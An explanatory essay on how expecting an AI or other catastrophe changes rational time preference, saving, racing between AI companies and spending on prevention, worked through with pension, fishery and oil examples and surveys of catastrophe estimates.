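# How expecting imminent catastrophe changes rational time preference and willingness to race

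## What does it mean to say that expected catastrophe changes time preference?

Time preference is the degree to which a person favours a benefit now over the same benefit later. It affects saving, because a saver gives up something today to have more later. It also affects trust, because a company that keeps an unwelcome promise usually does so for the sake of future dealings. Both the saver and the company assume they will have a future in which to benefit. People who think a catastrophe is close doubt that, and in 2026 they include senior researchers at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If this doubt makes it reasonable for a saver to spend, it may also make it reasonable for an AI company to pursue immediate gains or break a safety agreement with a rival.

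Suppose a 45-year-old is deciding whether to put $1,000 into a pension that pays out at 65. The fund earns 3% a year after inflation, so the $1,000 grows to about $1,806. The saver also thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, meaning an event that ends or permanently ruins the future an actor cares about. For simplicity, assume money is equally useful at both ages and a catastrophe makes the pension worthless.

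Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later, apart from any doubt that it will come. Suppose the saver's pure time preference is 1% a year. The $1,806 is then worth about $1,479 today, and paying in is the better choice. But if the danger continues at the same rate after the first ten years, the chance of reaching 65 with the world intact is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The pension's value falls to about $946, so the saver keeps the $1,000. The saver's pure time preference is still 1%, though an observer who saw only the cancelled payment might call it impatience. If the saver instead expects the danger to end after ten years, the pension is worth about $1,183, and the saver should pay in.

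*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) isolates the effect of doubt about survival by modeling people who have no pure time preference but face a yearly risk of dying and a separate yearly risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person in this model still discounts the future, at a rate equal to the sum of the two risks.

### From a probability to a yearly rate

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as "AI causes a catastrophe within ten years". That figure covers the whole ten years, whereas discounting needs a rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through T years is e^(−hT). If p is the credence in a catastrophe within those T years, the chance of getting through is also 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving gives:

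h = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 20% chance of catastrophe over ten years gives h = −ln(0.8)/10, or about 2.2% a year. A 50% chance over five years gives h = −ln(0.5)/5, or about 13.9% a year. Dividing 50% by five would give 10%, which is too low. A constant h of 10% a year gives only a 39% chance of catastrophe over five years, because each later year's risk applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

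The effective discount rate, the rate at which a rational actor discounts future benefits, is pure time preference plus the hazard rate. For the saver it is 1% plus 2.2%, or 3.2%, which is slightly above the fund's 3% return, so the pension is narrowly not worth saving for. At a hazard rate of 13.9%, the same pension would be worth about $92. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that put adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, while economists who model whole economies use about 5%. An extra 2.2 points is a large change to a 5% rate but a small one to a 33% rate.

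It also matters who is choosing. Background risk is the part of the catastrophe risk that an actor's choice does not change, and own-action risk is the part that the choice adds or removes. The danger from AI is all background risk for someone choosing a pension, but some of it is own-action risk for the head of an AI company deciding whether to skip a safety test.

### Racing, defection and extraction

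The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to think about rivals who would both gain from restraint. Suppose two AI companies have agreed to hold back their next systems until both finish their safety tests. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points. If one breaks it while the other holds back, the breaker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by breaking the agreement (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both companies break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. A company that expects many more dealings with its rival still has a reason to hold back, because breaking the agreement would gain it one point today but might lose it two in every later round. If the company expects a catastrophe, it gives those later points less weight.

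Defection is breaking a cooperative arrangement like this one for private gain. Racing is developing a technology as fast as possible even though slower development would be safer. A company can race without defecting if it has made no promises. Extraction is taking benefits now in a way that damages a resource, institution or relationship that would provide benefits later. A company that releases a half-tested system to get one good quarter, and uses up the trust of its customers and regulators, is extracting even if it has no rival.

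The opposite of racing is pacing, which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Researchers disagree about whether this situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, the trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In the paper's model, whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends partly on how bad they think losing control of AI would be.

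### How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is?

The most carefully specified recent numbers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely it is that an AI-related disaster will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

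These numbers have two limitations as inputs to a discount rate. First, they are medians, and the institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts or the spread of their answers, so a minority could have given much higher estimates. Second, nine in ten people might survive the event, and some of them might keep their pensions. However, a saver has no reason to count only AI catastrophes. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid.

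AI researchers as a group gave higher numbers to a vaguer question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered one version of a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so some of them must have given very high figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question more than two years later and averaged 50.5% before the event began, but these people had chosen to spend their time on the subject.

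The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on more than 4,000 researchers' answers to an open question about what worries them most. The centre concluded that existential threat is not their main concern. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry more about something else. What researchers worry about could affect their behaviour more than the estimates they give, since a belief that seldom comes to mind is unlikely to change anyone's savings.

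Individuals have given the highest estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no percentage but spoke of a "meaningful risk"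 of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

| Who | Event | Credence and period | Constant yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | AI-related, kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2050 | about 0.04% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | AI-related, kills over 10% of people | 5% by 2050 | about 0.2% |
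| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, no date | cannot be worked out |
| Hubinger | Extinction | over 10% in ten years | over 1% |
| Irving | Extinction | about 50%, no date | cannot be worked out |
| Williams | Extinction, without regulation or slowdown | 70% in three years | about 40% |

The lowest and highest rates in the table differ by a factor of about a thousand. The lowest would not change the pension decision, and the highest would make nearly all long-term saving pointless. The two undated figures can't be used for discounting, because 5% over twenty years implies a hazard rate five times as high as 5% over a century. Even small errors about dates can change the hazard rate a lot. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied hazard. Her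 main complaint, that such numbers aren't based on data, is fair, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, but a saver or a company acts on the credence it has, whether or not it is well founded.

Some widely reported surveys do not give respondents' probability of catastrophe. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a view about policy. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but "moderate" could mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another.

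### Forecasts of powerful AI are not forecasts of catastrophe

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, from which they infer that AI is already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace.

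These dates are for the arrival of a capability. The authors think the danger is grave and call for a pause, but someone could accept every date and still expect things to go well. Turning such a forecast into a credence in catastrophe requires a second number, the chance of catastrophe if the capability arrives. Someone who gives a 50% chance to arrival before 2028, and a 10% chance to catastrophe in the two years after arrival, has a 5% credence that both will happen.

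Timelines do affect when the danger falls. The constant-rate formula spreads risk evenly over a period, but many people who worry about AI expect little danger before some threshold and a great deal just after it. A 10% risk concentrated in two years is a hazard rate of about 5.3% a year in those years and zero outside them. This timing matters a lot to a company choosing between revenue in 2027 and a reputation that pays off in 2030. It doesn't matter for a pension that pays out in 2046, because the saver has to survive the dangerous years whenever they come before then.

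### Two ways the belief can act

Someone who expects a catastrophe expects a shorter future, so benefits that arrive late are worth less to them. If they think reckless action could cause the catastrophe, they also have more to lose by acting recklessly. Only the first effect applies in the pension example, but both apply to an AI company.

Suppose the company values an intact future at 100, sees a 20% background risk, and believes that racing would add a 5% chance of ruin in the cases where the world otherwise survives. The expected loss from racing is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 100, or 4, so a private gain of 3 would not justify it. If the company's estimate of the background risk rises to 50%, the expected loss falls to 2.5, and the same gain is enough. If the background risk stays at 20% and the company instead comes to think that racing adds a 15% chance of ruin, the figure Roussel and colleagues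 use for a racing state, the expected loss rises to 12. Both changes make the company more pessimistic, but the first gives it more reason to race and the second gives it much less.

Published credences rarely separate the two parts. Williams's 70% comes closest because it is his estimate for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. We would also need his estimate for a world that does slow down to tell how much of that danger he thinks people could still remove.

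## How much should a risk of catastrophe raise a rational discount rate?

Economists first added a hazard rate to pure time preference in order to study ordinary death. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Menahem Yaari worked out how people should spread their spending over a life of unknown length. Suppose first that someone knows they will live exactly T more years. Write c(t) for their spending at time t, u(c) for the wellbeing it brings (economists call this utility), and ρ for pure time preference. The value of the rest of that life is:

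U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

In reality nobody knows T, so the person averages U(T) over all the lengths their life might have. Spending in year 30 adds to the total in every life that lasts beyond year 30 and adds nothing in the shorter ones. Its weight in the average is therefore the probability of living that long. If s(t) is the probability of being alive at time t, expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀^∞ s(t) e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

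With a constant hazard rate h, the probability of surviving to time t is s(t) = e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the pure time discount factor e^(−ρt) gives e^(−(ρ+h)t), so a rational actor can add the hazard rate to the rate of pure time preference. The argument holds for any cause of death, so h can include the risk of the world ending.

The derivation assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, pointed out that this rules out a common kind of caution. Many people would especially hate a life that was both short and poor, and they can avoid it by enjoying more while they are young. Suppose someone is sure of one period of life and has an 80% chance of a second. Under Yaari's formula, with no pure time preference, wellbeing in the second period counts for 0.8 as much as wellbeing in the first.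 But suppose the person values a whole life at the square root of its total wellbeing, which makes them averse to gambling with that total. If they plan one unit of wellbeing in each period, a little extra in the second is worth only about 0.74 as much as a little extra in the first, so a 20% risk produces a 26% discount.

For cautious people of this sort, then, the risk should raise the discount rate by at least the hazard rate. Bommier showed that his theory and Yaari's can fit the same behaviour as long as the risk of death stays the same, and noted that nobody had tested Yaari's model by comparing people who face different risks. The theories differ on what happens when the risk changes, as it does for someone who has just come to expect a catastrophe, so Yaari's formula is least certain in the case most relevant here.

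### Death and extinction

People also care about what happens after they die. In Growiec and Prettner's model, M is the yearly risk of human extinction, and m is the yearly risk that any one person dies if humanity survives. A selfish person's discount factor, the weight they give next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, is (1−M)(1−m), their chance of escaping both risks.

Someone who cares about their family line, counting a descendant's wellbeing as equal to their own, discounts the future by the factor (1−M)(1−m)(1+b), where M is the risk of extinction, m is the ordinary death rate and b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1−m)(1+b) equals 1 and only 1−M is left. A parent's death doesn't reduce the value of saving, because a child will spend the money instead, but extinction does, because it kills the children too.

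Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary case. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so for a genetic lineage, births only partly make up for deaths. The table assumes a constant population size, an extinction risk of 2.2% and a death risk of 1% a year. The exponent α measures how much of the genome births pass on, and is set to one half for the genetic lineage.

| What the actor cares about | Discount factor | Weight on a benefit in 30 years, no extinction risk | The same with extinction risk |
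|---|---|---|---|
| Own life only | (1−M)(1−m) | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Genetic lineage | (1−M)(1−m)^(1−α) | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Whole family line | 1−M | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The extinction risk roughly halves the weight in every row. A higher risk of personal death would lower the first two figures and leave the third unchanged. A devoted parent might therefore keep saving after learning they have a fatal illness, but could stop if they believed extinction was coming. Growiec and Prettner conclude that extinction risk raises impatience at least as much as an equal risk of personal death, and argue that this impatience also discourages spending on prevention.

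This conclusion depends on population growth, because someone who counts every descendant equally gives more weight to a future with more of them. If the population grows by 1% a year, the family's discount rate falls from 2.2% to about 1.2%. The conclusion also applies only to extinction, whereas some forecasts of AI catastrophe concern events that kill a tenth of humanity. If such an event killed people at random, a 5% chance of it would give each person a 0.5% chance of dying, and most families would still have descendants.

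### A known date

Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where everyone knows the date of extinction, T. Expected utility is then the sum of (1−m)^t u(c_t) from year 0 to year T. M no longer appears in the formula, and T only sets where the sum stops. Someone who is certain that the world will end in ten years should therefore compare year three with year four exactly as they did before, but give no weight to year eleven.

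The discount rate in this case is a poor guide to how much the person will save. Suppose someone has $400,000, earns no interest, and wants to spend the same amount every year. If they expect to live another 40 years, they can spend $10,000 a year. If they know that everything ends in ten years, they can spend $40,000 a year. Their spending quadruples even though their discount rate hasn't changed. If a researcher offered them $100 today or $110 next month, they would be as willing to wait as anyone else.

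Uncertainty about when the world will end is what justifies discounting benefits that would come before then. If it might end in any year, each further year of delay adds some risk of losing a benefit, and so lowers the benefit's value a little more.

### Permanent and temporary dangers

The pension was worth more if the danger ended after ten years than if it continued, and the gap is wider for more distant benefits. If the chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is 20%, a danger that then ends reduces the value of all later benefits by a fifth. A permanent hazard also removes another fifth of what is left in every later decade.

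| Years from now | Chance of no catastrophe, permanent hazard | Chance of no catastrophe, danger ends after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 64% | 80% |
| 50 | 33% | 80% |
| 100 | 11% | 80% |

With no risk of catastrophe, an income of $1 a year forever is worth $100 today to someone with a pure time preference of 1%. The temporary danger reduces that to about $81, and the permanent one to about $31. People who expect the danger from AI to cluster around the arrival of very capable systems are closer to the temporary case, so the danger gives them no extra reason to prefer a benefit in 2050 to one in 2090.

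The best-known example of discounting for the risk of extinction is Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, written for the British government. Stern held that being born later doesn't make a person's wellbeing less important, and that the main legitimate reason to give it less weight is that the person may never exist. He set the discount rate for this risk at 0.1% a year, which implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Growiec and Prettner's 1−M applies the same principle.

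On Stern's figure, wellbeing a century from now has a weight of about 0.90. Someone who accepts that figure and adds a 20% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years should lower the weight to 0.72 if they expect the added risk to end after that decade, or to about 0.10 if they expect it to continue at the same rate. People with either expectation could give the same answer to a survey question about the next decade, but those who expect the risk to end have a strong reason to invest in the next century, while those who expect it to continue have very little.

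### Uncertainty about the hazard itself

So far the hazard has been a known number, but most people are unsure of it. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2% a year forever or 10% a year forever. The average is 5.1%, but using that for every future date would be a mistake, as the table shows.

| Years from now | Chance of survival if hazard is 0.2% | Chance of survival if hazard is 10% | Average of the two | What a constant 5.1% would give | Average hazard for those who get this far |
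|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% | 67% | 60% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 96% | 14% | 55% | 36% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 46% | 8% | 0.3% |

The average hazard falls over time because a world that lasts 50 years probably had a low hazard all along. If the hazard were 10% a year, almost certainly nobody would be left in year 50 to receive a benefit, so that possibility hardly affects how much less a benefit is worth in year 51 than in year 50.

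Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved a general version of this for uncertain interest rates. We should average the discount factor, meaning the weight on each date, rather than the rate. Over time, the weight under any higher rate shrinks exponentially relative to the weight under the lowest, so the combined rate falls towards the lowest rate that could be right. Economists argued about this for years because another seemingly reasonable way of averaging interest rates gave the opposite answer. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, concluded that the long-run rate falls to its lowest possible value if people plan their spending optimally. Hazards are a simpler case because the chance of surviving to a date is the average of the chances under each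 hypothesis.

Peter Sozou published a related result in 1998, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* restates it. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that lower hazards are more likely than higher ones, the weight on a benefit t years away is exactly 1/(1 + kt). With a mean hazard of 5% a year, a benefit in 20 years keeps half its value and one in a century keeps about a sixth. If the hazard were known to be 5%, they would keep 37% and under 1%. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often associate it with impulsiveness, because hyperbolic discounters may abandon their plans as the moment of choice approaches. Someone who discounts this way because the hazard is uncertain needn't abandon their plans. If they correctly lower their estimate of the hazard after each year without a catastrophe,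 their old plans still look right.

Uncertainty about the hazard matters a lot for projects that pay off over generations but very little for business decisions. In the example with two possible hazards, the chance of surviving three years is 86.7%, compared with 85.8% under a constant hazard of 5.1%. An executive deciding whether to protect a reputation for the next three years can therefore just use the average hazard.

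### Expecting to be rich, or to lose a job

People who take AI seriously often think it might make everyone rich, and this belief also weakens the motive to save. An extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so people who expect to be much richer later have little reason to go without now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered two outcomes: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction. In standard economic models, expecting either one leads people to save less, which should push up interest rates.

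Expected growth in spending can affect how much a person should discount future dollars far more than a risk of catastrophe does. A common assumption is that someone who spends ten times as much gets a tenth as much benefit from an extra dollar. On that assumption, spending that grows by 30% a year adds nearly 30 percentage points to the yearly rate at which a person should discount future dollars, while a 20% risk of ruin over ten years adds 2.2. Strictly, the growth term isn't part of the effective discount rate, because the person cares about the future as much as before but expects to need money less. But either expecting to die or expecting to become rich could lead someone to empty a savings account, so an observer can't tell from the spending which one the person expects.

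In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. Schrager, who is optimistic about AI, replies that it can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Musk's prediction also depends on everyone getting a share of the wealth, and people who live on wages may not get one if AI takes over their work.

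Maresca (2025) modeled this problem in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assuming that AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives and that productivity then grows by 30% a year. Whoever controls the AI receives the income that used to go to workers, and λ sets how much that control depends on wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share and loses nothing. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another when AI arrives permanently gets 10% more AI labour.

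With λ at 0, households expect only growth, and they respond as Chow and colleagues predict. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital. With λ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of output. All households begin with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none gains a larger share and all have consumed less. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

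Maresca concedes that 80% is extreme and that real households would respond less. Their beliefs about AI differ, and many can't cut their spending that far. The model also leaves out extinction, which would make the contest less attractive, because a larger share of AI labour is worth having only if its owner survives. The direction of the effect is still plausible. People who expect early wealth to decide who controls a transformed economy have a reason to accumulate as much as they can beforehand, whereas the discount rate alone would suggest that they spend freely. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper in which Maresca allows households to differ. In that model, AI that automates most labour can push the interest rate on safe assets close to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year.

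### The pension in four futures

The 45-year-old with $1,000 to put into a pension should pay in, even with a 20% chance of ruin in the next ten years and ordinary life otherwise. That risk lowers the present value of the fund's $1,806 from $1,479 to $1,183, which is still more than the $1,000 paid in.

Now suppose that 30 of those 80 points belong to a future in which AI makes the saver ten times richer, so that each dollar benefits them only a tenth as much. The pension's value falls to $784, so the saver should keep the $1,000, which the risk of ruin alone did not justify.

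Finally, suppose that 10 of those 30 points belong to a future in which the economy booms but the saver loses their wages and must live on half their usual spending. A dollar is then worth twice as much to them as usual. The pension's value rises to $1,065, so it is worth paying into again.

| Future | Benefit from a dollar at 65 | Everyone shares in plenty: chance | Contribution to value today | Some are left out: chance | Contribution to value today |
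|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 0 | 20% | $0 | 20% | $0 |
| Ordinary life | 1 | 50% | $739 | 50% | $739 |
| Saver is ten times richer | 0.1 | 30% | $44 | 20% | $30 |
| Economy booms, saver loses wages | 2 | 0% | $0 | 10% | $296 |
| Total, rounded | | | $784 | | $1,065 |

These results depend on both how much the fund pays in each future and how much a dollar benefits the saver there. The table assumes the fund pays $1,806 in every future except ruin. A fund that owned shares in successful AI companies might pay ten times as much in the future where the saver is ten times richer. The larger payment would exactly cancel the smaller benefit from each dollar, and the pension would be worth $1,183 again.

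The zero in the first row is an assumption too. If p is the chance of catastrophe and w is the benefit of a dollar afterwards compared with ordinary life, the risk multiplies the value of a future dollar by (1 − p) + pw. When w is 0, as in extinction, the multiplier is the chance of survival and the hazard works exactly like a discount rate. If the saver lives through the disaster and needs money as much as before, w is 1 and the risk gives no reason to discount. If they come out of it poor but with their savings intact, w could be 3. A 20% risk would then multiply the pension's value by 1.4, and the saver should put away more because of the danger. People who store food or buy gold are preparing for that kind of catastrophe.

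Even a saver who decides against this $1,000 payment shouldn't necessarily stop saving. The less someone has saved, the poorer they will be in old age if no catastrophe happens, and the more each extra dollar will help them then. Many Americans are already in this position, as surveys consistently show a large share behind on retirement savings or with almost nothing set aside (Fortune, 2026). If the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, someone who faces a permanent hazard of 2.2% a year should plan to spend about 5% less at 65 than at 45. At a permanent 13.9% a year, the hazard that made the pension worth only $92, they should plan to spend about 91% less.

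## Does a greater danger weaken the case for preventing it?

The saver in the pension example can't make a catastrophe less likely, but governments and AI companies may be able to, by funding safety research or slowing down. Growiec and Prettner argue that fear of extinction can lead them to do less of this, even though a greater danger seems to call for more. They call this the paradox of doom.

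Prevention costs money now and brings benefits later. People who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, so they value those benefits less and are less willing to fund prevention. If they do less, the danger grows and they become even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one reason why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. A more familiar reason is that people dismiss dangers that have never materialised. On their account, correcting that mistake might not help much, because people who took the danger seriously would discount the future more heavily.

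They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. These people can approve the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time, which makes them more patient again. The exception is broad, since nobody would knowingly pay for prevention that they expected to fail. Growiec and Prettner had reached a more hopeful result earlier that year in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In that paper's model, a rational person spends heavily on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and in some cases would rather not develop the technology at all. Whether the paradox holds therefore depends on how much people facing different levels of danger value a given reduction in risk.

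### Reducing a permanent danger

A short derivation, meant only as an illustration, shows when the paradox holds. Suppose an intact world provides a benefit u every year, pure time preference is r, and there is a permanent hazard rate h. The future is then worth:

V = ∫₀^∞ u e^(−(r+h)t) dt = u / (r + h)

Let r be 2%. If the hazard is 1% a year, the future is worth about 33.3u, or 33 years of benefits. A measure that permanently cuts the hazard by 0.1 percentage points raises this to 34.5u, a gain of about 1.15u. If the hazard is 10%, the future is worth only 8.3u, and the same cut adds about 0.07u. The cut is worth about a sixteenth as much when the danger is ten times greater, because the remaining 9.9% hazard would probably end the world before the improvement had time to matter.

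So the paradox is real for small, fixed cuts to a permanent hazard. It mostly disappears for larger ones.

| Permanent measure | Gain if the hazard is 1% | Gain if the hazard is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the hazard by 0.1 points | 1.15u | 0.07u |
| Halves the hazard | 6.7u | 6.0u |
| Ends the hazard | 16.7u | 41.7u |

Some preventive measures remove a share of the danger. For example, a test that catches half of all dangerous AI systems prevents more disasters when there are more such systems.

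But most measures won't last forever. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) considers one that reduces the risk of extinction only in the current century, and gives future people's wellbeing the same weight as our own. If every century carries a 20% risk, the expected future is worth four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life in either case, because the measure removes more risk when the danger is high, but the future it protects is proportionally shorter. Removing one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% per century as when it is 20%.

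Thorstad directs this argument at philosophers who believe both that extinction is likely and that preventing it is astronomically valuable. If the danger is permanent, each belief counts against the other.

### Getting through a temporary danger

Suppose the danger comes once and the world is safe afterwards. If p is the chance of catastrophe and V is the value of the safe future, the expected value is (1 − p)V. Removing one percentage point of risk adds 0.01V, whether the risk falls from 80% to 79% or from 2% to 1%. With pure time preference at 2% and no later hazard, V is 50u, so removing a point is worth 0.5u, or six months of benefits. Halving a 2% risk therefore gains 0.5u, and halving a 20% risk gains 5u. In this case a greater danger never weakens the case for prevention, and it strengthens the case for measures that remove a given share of the risk.

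The value of reducing a danger depends heavily on how soon the danger will end. In one of Thorstad's examples, a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will probably live a long and happy life if they survive it. They should spend a lot on protecting themselves. If the same daily danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to humanity by supposing that each century carries a 20% risk of extinction until the risk falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

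Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon, since future technologies may be more destructive than ours. But he leaves aside the argument that AI could itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage the other risks. People who expect a few very dangerous years followed by lasting safety can consistently think that catastrophe is likely and that preventing it is worth a great deal.

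The more likely an early catastrophe is, the stronger the reason to prefer preventive measures that work quickly. A research programme that takes five years to produce anything has a 95% chance of finishing before the catastrophe if the hazard is 1% a year, but only a 61% chance if it is 10%.

### Using up a resource that may be lost

Long before they studied AI, economists asked a similar question about how the owner of a natural resource should respond to the threat of losing it. As a simple example, suppose an oil owner can sell a barrel for $60 today or leave it in the ground for a year, when the price will be $62.40. At an interest rate of 3%, next year's sale is worth $60.58 today, so the owner should wait. If there is a 5% chance that the government seizes the field before then, waiting is worth only $57.55 and the owner should pump now. In *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty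 about Possible Nationalization* (1975), Ngo Van Long showed how the fear of seizure can lead owners to deplete a resource faster. A seizure leaves the oil intact but ends the owner's income from it, so the threat works like a higher discount rate.

Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon tested the idea across countries in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (2000). They used political conditions, such as the type of government and the amount of political violence, and how these related to investment to estimate how secure ownership was. Countries with less secure ownership had less forest, as Long's argument would suggest, but they also extracted petroleum more slowly. People can cut down trees with little equipment, whereas an oil company has to pay for wells that take years to earn back their cost, so it may never drill if it expects to lose the field.

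Expecting a catastrophe could likewise make it more attractive for an AI company to release a finished system early, which brings in money at once, and less attractive to build a data centre that takes many years to pay for itself.

Unlike Long's oil owner, who can't change the chance of seizure, a fishery owner can often change the chance of collapse, because heavy fishing may cause it. In *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) worked out how the best policy depends on whether the owner's choices affect the risk, and on whether the collapse destroys the fish or only makes them breed more slowly.

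| What happens to the fish | Background risk only | Own-action risk |
|---|---|---|
| They die out | Fish more | Could be more or less |
| They survive but breed more slowly | No change | Fish less |

If the fish may die out whatever the owner does, any fish left in the water might never reach the market, so the owner should add the hazard rate to the discount rate. Suppose a stock can grow by up to 20% a year when fish are scarce, and the owner's discount rate is 2%. With no risk of collapse, the owner should keep the stock at 45% of its natural level. With a yearly hazard of 10%, the best level drops to 20%, and with a hazard of 18%, the owner should catch all the fish.

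When the event only slows breeding, the owner can still sell the remaining fish afterwards, so a background risk of this kind gives no reason to catch them sooner. This result relies on a simplifying assumption by Polasky and colleagues that the price of fish and the cost of catching them stay constant. If fishing makes the slowdown more likely, the owner has a reason to fish less and no opposing reason to fish more.

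The remaining case, in which the owner's own fishing may wipe out the stock, is closest to that of an AI company whose choices could cause extinction. The owner has a reason to take more now, because the stock may be lost, and a reason to take less, because restraint can help prevent that loss. William Reed found in the 1980s that either reason could outweigh the other, so we need to know how strongly the owner's choices affect the risk. Polasky and colleagues also describe work by Brozović and Schlenker on a lake-like system that random shocks can push over a threshold. As the shocks become more variable, the best policy is at first to take more care, then to take less once they vary so much that care hardly changes the chance of crossing the threshold.

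### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers are willing to pay to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head.

In Jones's model, people spend money for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of the decade. In the main example, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that, if future generations are given no value, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending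 to 29.5% of GDP.

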